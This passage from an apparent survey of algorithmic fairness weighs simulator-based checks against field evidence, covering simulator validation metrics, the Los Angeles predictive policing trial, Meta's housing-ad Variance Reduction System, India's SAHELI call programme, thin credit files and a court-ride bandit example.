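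Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, explain why the response to a change needs its own check. They discuss simulated online communities in which language models play the users, and describe an imaginary test of a bot that replies to uncivil messages. In the simulation, 30% of discussions escalate to severe harassment without the bot and 8% do with it. If the bot never makes matters worse, the probability that it would have prevented a given escalation is

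1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73.

Goyal and colleagues call such a figure "simulator-conditional". It is a sound causal estimate for the simulated community, because the researchers control who gets the bot and nothing else differs. It applies to a real community only if both percentages are close to the real ones. Suppose the real rate without the bot is also 30%, so the simulator matches past data exactly, but real users find the bot patronising and 20% of discussions still escalate. The probability is then only 0.33, and researchers could not discover the mistake from records made before the bot was introduced.

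They propose testing simulators on interventions whose real effects researchers have already measured, such as bans and explanations for removed posts. In lending, these would be past changes in approval thresholds or interest rates. A simulator that predicted the effects of several such changes well would deserve some trust when predicting the effects of a similar one. Success with small changes in thresholds would not show that the simulator could predict what happens when a bank stops using credit scores.

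### Preserving the ranking of methods

A ranking claim needs only the right order of methods, which researchers can check with a rank correlation. If they rank n methods by their simulated results and again by their real ones, and d is the difference between a method's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five lending policies rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by their simulated recall gaps and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by their real ones. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. With only five policies, a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.8 about 7% of the time, so even a value this high could be due to chance.

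The correlation can also hide which ranking mistake matters. If the policy ranked first in the simulator comes last in reality and the other four keep their order, the correlation is 0. The simulator would still help a bank avoid the worst of those four, but a bank that adopted the policy ranked first would get the worst of all five.

Such a reversal at the top is a real danger because training favors whatever earns a high score in the simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) compared how well navigation software performed in a simulated building and on a real robot. Some of the software had learned to slide along walls in the simulator, taking shortcuts that the real robot could not take. Simulated scores predicted real performance poorly until the team changed the simulator's settings. Similarly, a lending algorithm that approves everyone because simulated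 defaults cost little is exploiting its simulator.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about which ones are acceptable. Suppose five policies have simulated gaps of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 percentage points, and the real gaps are twice as large. The rank correlation is 1, but if the limit is 5 points, four policies pass in the simulator and only one passes in reality.

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a simulated pass fails in this way, which they call false clearance risk. They ran smart-light commands both in a simulator and on real devices, using a camera to check the real lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator, but the camera images showed 42 failures (17.5%). These failures lasted less than a second. In some, for example, a lamp was still on when it was checked a tenth of a second after the command. Checks made after the lights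 had settled did not detect these failures. Whether a simulated pass held up therefore depended on the timing of the check, and the same could be true of a credit gap that closes after ten years but widens in the first two.

Zhan and colleagues also tried a second simulator, but it never disagreed with the first on cases both covered, so it exposed none of the failures. Real measurements were more useful, even for situations they did not cover directly. In all 11 later sessions, a simple risk estimate based on earlier physical trials predicted failures better than an estimate that ignored what kind of result the test was checking. The experiment used smart lights, which are much simpler than borrowers, but it suggests that researchers with a limited budget may learn more from a few real measurements than from another simulator.

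### What a check on a lending simulator would take

A bank that has changed its approval threshold could check a lending simulator against its own records. It would set up the simulator using only data from before the change, record the gap the simulator predicts between the groups, and compare that with the actual gap after the change. It should also record the forecast that the gap will stay the same, since a simulator that is no more accurate than this forecast adds nothing.

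The test needs a manageable amount of data. If about 90% of borrowers repay, measuring a change in the gap between two groups' repayment rates to within 2 percentage points takes about 3,500 borrowers from each group before the change and as many after it, or 14,000 in all. A guarantee from the simulation lemma would require far more data, a million or more loans at a single credit score, because it would have to cover every possible prediction instead of the one the bank is testing.

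A comparison of before and after would also include the effects of other changes, such as a recession. The bank could avoid this with a small field trial, applying the new threshold to a random selection of applicants, as the retailer did with its products. Checking a ranking of policies is harder, because the bank would need real results for several of them, and most banks have probably tried only a few.

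## Evidence from field trials and deployed systems

Most of the software that banks and police forces use to make decisions is not reinforcement learning. A lender typically uses a statistical model to estimate each applicant's chance of default and approves those it considers safe enough, and a predictive policing program forecasts where crime will happen. Developers may refit these models on new data, but the software does not try out decisions to learn which ones work best over time. Two deployed systems are closer to reinforcement learning. Meta's Variance Reduction System uses it to adjust who sees housing ads, and SAHELI models the choice of which mothers an Indian charity should phone as a set of small MDPs.

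Field evidence on fair reinforcement learning is scarce. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) noted that few technical proposals for fair decisions had been stress-tested in real-world systems. Results from simpler systems still help, because a feedback loop can arise without a learning algorithm. If officers go to a street because of a map and make arrests there, the effect on that street is the same whatever kind of program drew the map.

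### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested crime forecasts with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In Los Angeles, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with twenty target boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. A random draw decided whether they got a map made by an algorithm or one made by a human crime analyst, and they did not know that there were two kinds. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) then used arrest records from the Los Angeles trial to look for racial bias.

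The algorithm temporarily raises its forecast for an area above the usual crime rate after each recorded event there. In an invented example, an area normally has 0.10 crimes a day, a burglary raises the forecast to 0.13, and half of the increase is gone after a week. Brantingham and colleagues describe a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac, who fed racially biased drug arrests from Oakland into the same kind of algorithm. Each arrest raised the forecast for its area, which could bring more patrols and then more arrests.

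The table shows arrests on days with the analyst's map, then on days with the algorithm's map. The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for an unequal number of days.

| Division | Arrests | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 / 1,092 | 11.5% / 10.8% | 68.9% / 69.2% | 19.6% / 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 / 1,531 | 14.9% / 14.9% | 57.4% / 57.5% | 27.6% / 27.6% |
| Southwest | 2,840 / 2,702 | 66.4% / 67.3% | 29.7% / 30.0% | 3.9% / 2.7% |

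Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests. If arrests are independent of each other, the figures for whole divisions rule out a change of more than about 2 percentage points in the Black share of arrests, averaged over the three divisions. The largest discrepancy is in Southwest, where arrests of white people fell from 110 to 73. A shift that large in the white share would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time in a single comparison, but the table allows nine comparisons, and arrests of Black and Latino people in Southwest also fell slightly.

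The evidence is much weaker inside the target boxes, where a feedback loop would start. Arrests in the boxes rose from 169 to 326 under the algorithm. In Southwest, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 to 158, and their share of arrests there rose from 70% to 76%. With so few arrests, the change in share could plausibly range from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's better choice of places, since the boxes it chose also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because officers who spend time in a box may also record crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported. That would lower arrests per recorded crime without any change in how officers treat people.

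The trial doesn't refute the simulated feedback loops, because the Los Angeles algorithm used different data. It forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report, whereas Lum and Isaac used drug arrests, which depend heavily on where officers go. The urn model also predicts much less distortion when residents' reports enter the data. The doubling of arrests in the boxes fits the first half of the simulated loop, in which officers make more arrests in the areas the map marks, but the second half, in which those arrests change the next map, was largely missing. A department that fed its own arrests into the same algorithm could get a very different result.

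A slow feedback loop would have been hard to detect in any case. The trial lasted 167 to 239 days, depending on the division, and the published comparison pools all the days, so it would not show a gap that grew from month to month. Police also used the algorithm's and the analyst's maps in the same neighbourhoods on alternating days. If a patrol deters crime for some time after it leaves, part of the algorithm's effect would carry over into the analyst's days and make the two maps' results look more alike.

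Because the trial compared the algorithm's maps with an analyst's, it would have shown no difference if both led to equally biased arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that it cannot show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased. The trial also did not measure stops and searches. Los Angeles police had about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6% of them were arrests. Brantingham and colleagues think it unlikely that stops rose without affecting arrests, but they lacked the data to check.

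Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, also had a commercial interest in the result because they co-founded and directed PredPol, the company that sold predictive policing software, as Brantingham and colleagues disclose. Random assignment and published counts still make the arrest results easier to trust than a company's summary. The drop in crime that would justify using the software is less certain. Crime fell by 7.4% at the average level of patrol under the algorithm and by 3.5% under the analysts, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* reports that a randomised evaluation of another forecasting model, in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

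### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over its housing ads. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide which users saw an ad (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms*). Meta settled within days. It denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw the ads.

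The settlement compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. An advertiser might target adults in one city, for example. Meta takes everyone who fits that description and calculates what share of all their recent ad views went to each group. It then calculates each group's share of the views of this particular ad. The settlement calls the difference "variance":

½ Σ |eligible share − actual share|,

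summed over the groups. If women account for 50% of the eligible views and 62% of the actual ones, the variance is 12%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men to remove the gap. Because the baseline counts views and not people, a group that uses Facebook less also counts for less.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's system. Ads compete in an auction for each free space on a user's screen. When a housing ad enters the auction, the controller receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the direction of the ad's current gaps, but not the user's race or gender. It then raises the ad's bid or leaves it alone, and a later version can also lower it. Separate controllers for gender and race each vote, and a tie counts against raising the bid.

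During training, the controller gets a reward for each view by a group that has seen too little of the ad and a penalty for each view by a group that has seen too much. To protect privacy, it gets only the total for a batch of views, with random noise added, so it has to infer from many batches which kinds of user tend to improve the total.

Timmaraju and colleagues set this up as an MDP but assume that the controller's actions don't affect which users and states come next. The best policy is then to maximise the immediate reward, as in a contextual bandit, where decisions have no later consequences. The system thus leaves out the long-term effects that motivate most of the simulated benchmarks. That may be reasonable over a few days, but over months the system changes which ads people see and can click on, and Meta trains the user summaries on clicks.

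This system also allows a rare comparison between a fairness simulator and the real world, because Meta replayed its auction logs in a simulator and then ran a two-week live test. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%.

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
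| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

The simulator identified the better version but overstated the benefit every time. For the better version, it predicted that 8% of the original gender failures would remain, but about 24% did. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra infrastructure that the live system needs and the simulator's imperfect model of the auction. The correct ranking is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random guess between two versions would be right half the time. The simulator also started from detailed logs of real auctions, and the toy lending environment has no comparable data.

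### Targets, results and costs

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months, and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirms that Meta met every target for May to August 2024. The table shows the figures for ads with more than 1,000 views.

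| Limit on variance | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these percentages from aggregated data that Meta supplied and tested Meta's procedures on artificial data. These checks could catch errors in the calculation but were less likely to reveal errors in the underlying counts.

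Race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, is the least certain part of the measurement. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to how confident an estimate must be before Meta uses it. Assigning people to the wrong group can make a gap between groups look smaller. If the method misclassified 20% of each of two equally large groups as the other, a real gap of 8 points would appear as 4.8 (8 × 0.6), and the ad would pass a 5% limit that it should fail.

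Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, object to the targets themselves. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no gender gap by this measure. The targets also count large and small ads equally. In a sample of political ads, used as a stand-in, the largest 19% of ads received 79% of all views. The settlement therefore allows Meta to meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest ads, and so most views, unadjusted, though they do not claim that Meta did this.

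They also tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of ads. The ads in each pair were identical, except that they labelled one as a housing ad, which switched the system on. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience balanced by race and gender. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 tests of gender, the variance was already below 5% without the system.

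Imana and colleagues could not see the official baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that had the system switched on. This favours Meta, because those ads were bound to look close to their own average. The finding still has some value as evidence, because the system brought ads as different as one for golf and one for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women close to the same racial mix.

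On average, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people with the system switched on, and reaching each person cost 12.0% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, fewer people in each group saw it, an effect researchers call levelling down. Earlier simulations of ad delivery had predicted that fairness rules could cause this. The toy lending environment also allows levelling down, but it has no auction or rival advertisers, so it could not have predicted who would pay for the adjustment or how much.

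Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so the extra cost seems to come from Meta's design and not from the goal itself. Meta's system evidently did much less for job and credit ads, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily, than for housing ads, where the law required it. With a housing label, 43–44% of the hair product ad's audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55–60%, closer to the 60–65% without any adjustment.

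The settlement put Meta under court oversight through June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Unless the court extended it, that oversight has ended. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no review of the agreement's last 22 months, which began after August 2024. Repeating the paired test, which cost at most $1,440 in advertising, could show whether Meta still adjusts housing ads.

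### Calls to mothers in India

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and the charity has too few health workers to call them all. SAHELI, which the charity built with academic and Google researchers, recommends whom to call each week. It models each mother as an MDP with two main states, listening and not listening, and two actions, calling and not calling. Choosing whom to call is a restless bandit problem because the mothers' states keep changing whether or not anyone calls.

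The value of a call depends on how much it raises a mother's chance of listening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a call would raise one mother's chance of listening next week from 80% to 85%, a second mother's from 20% to 50%, and a third's from 5% to 10%. If only one call is available, it should go to the second mother, whose chance would rise by 30 percentage points. SAHELI makes this kind of comparison over many weeks, using transition probabilities that it estimates from past participants.

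*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate et al., 2022) tested the approach on 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. It compared calls chosen by the algorithm with calls made in a fixed rotation and with no calls. The algorithm reduced drops in engagement by about 30%. This is much better evidence of usefulness than a simulated return, because it comes from how mothers responded to actual calls. But the trial measured whether mothers listened to the messages, which matters only if the messages improve health.

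The average also doesn't show who benefited. In the example, the third mother is the least likely to listen and gets no call. If mothers like her are more common among poorer families, perhaps because they share a phone, the algorithm could help the programme as a whole while widening the gap between rich and poor. To find out, researchers would have to compare the effect of the calls across income groups, which takes more participants than estimating one average.

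The attention allocation environment is the closest toy equivalent to SAHELI, and it models the later consequences of ignoring a place. But its sites all respond to attention in much the same way, whereas the fairness problem in SAHELI arises because people respond differently. SAHELI's data also leaves out mothers without a phone.

### Thin credit files

The lending environment assumes that two people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. Using data on real American borrowers, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups. The main reason was the credit records themselves, which often contain little information (lenders call these "thin files"), rather than the way the scoring models use them.

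A noisy credit score can be right on average and still exclude creditworthy people. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 95% chance of repaying a loan and the other half have a 55% chance. Long credit histories let the bank distinguish the two halves of group A, but the files in group B are so thin that everyone gets the same estimate of 75%. If the bank requires an estimate of at least 80%, it lends to half of group A and nobody in group B, although the groups are equally creditworthy and the estimates are correct on average in both. If it required only 70%, everyone in group B would get a loan, but still only half of group A.

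Blattner and Nelson estimated that making credit scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. They measured the difference in precision using real records, but the estimate of a half comes from an economic model of what lenders would do with better scores. Nobody has tested this prediction by changing the scores.

Most of the lending simulations, including the version with a hidden repayment trait, assume that scores are equally precise for both groups, which this evidence contradicts. The simulations also cannot represent an extra benefit of lending to someone with little credit history: the loan creates a record that makes the next score more informative. A simulator could include this by giving each person both a true repayment probability and an estimate that improves with every loan. Lending slightly more to group B might then look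 better, because some refused applicants are good borrowers whom the bank cannot yet recognise.

### Learning a fair policy for court rides

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider a different trade-off in *Learning to Be Fair*. Their example is a government programme that offers free rides to people with court dates, who may face jail if they miss court. Suppose the programme has $1,200, and a ride costs $10 for people in group A, who live near the court, and $40 for people in group B. Spending equally on both groups pays for 60 rides in A and 15 in B. Spending everything on A pays for 120 rides, 45 more in total, but gives B nothing.

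They argue that no fixed fairness rule should settle this. In their method, the people concerned first state how much they value equal spending compared with more court appearances. A bandit algorithm then offers rides, learns who responds to them and adjusts the policy towards the stated preference. This problem cannot arise in the attention environment, because a unit of attention takes the same resources everywhere.

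The ride programme is hypothetical, and the learning algorithm has been tested only in simulations. These can show that the algorithm finds a good policy if people respond as assumed, but not how many people a free ride would bring to court. In a real experiment by some of the same researchers, automated text message reminders reduced incarceration for missed court dates. This supports the idea that practical help can change court attendance, but reminders cost almost the same for everyone, so they avoid the conflict over spending.

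### Weaknesses of field evidence

A field trial tests a policy under only one set of conditions, such as the police chief and economy Los Angeles had in 2012. Randomising the days or the participants separates the policy's effect from those conditions, but it doesn't show whether the effect would be the same under others. Repeating the trial elsewhere would help, which is practical for $20 ads but much harder for police patrols.

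Follow-up is also usually short. The ad tests lasted a day, the main comparison of calls to mothers lasted seven weeks, and the policing trial lasted less than eight months. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, notes that today's empirical methods are limited in what they can show about long-term effects that involve feedback loops. Simulations can cover decades, but they have to assume the responses that a long trial would measure.

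Selective labels are also a problem in the field. A bank that randomly applies one of two approval thresholds learns whether applicants who score between them repay, but it observes no repayment outcomes for applicants below both unless it also lends to a few of them at random.

The organisation that runs a system often chooses what to measure, and that choice can determine the result. The same textbook chapter discusses a study of Uber drivers, co-written by current and former Uber employees, which found that women earned 7% less per hour than men. The study attributed the gap to differences in location, experience and driving speed, and concluded that discrimination by customers or the algorithm played no part. But women were far more likely to stop driving for Uber, and the study did not examine whether harassment by passengers was a reason. If it was, discrimination would have lowered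 women's pay by reducing their experience, and the study would have attributed that loss to experience alone.

Meta's results have a similar limitation. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) lists the Variance Reduction System among the few cases in which a company worked to fix a discriminatory algorithm, but he also argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". For housing ads, the outcome that matters is whether people find homes they would otherwise have missed. Guidehouse checked shares of ad views, and Imana and colleagues also measured the number of people reached and the cost, but neither tracked whether anyone signed a lease.
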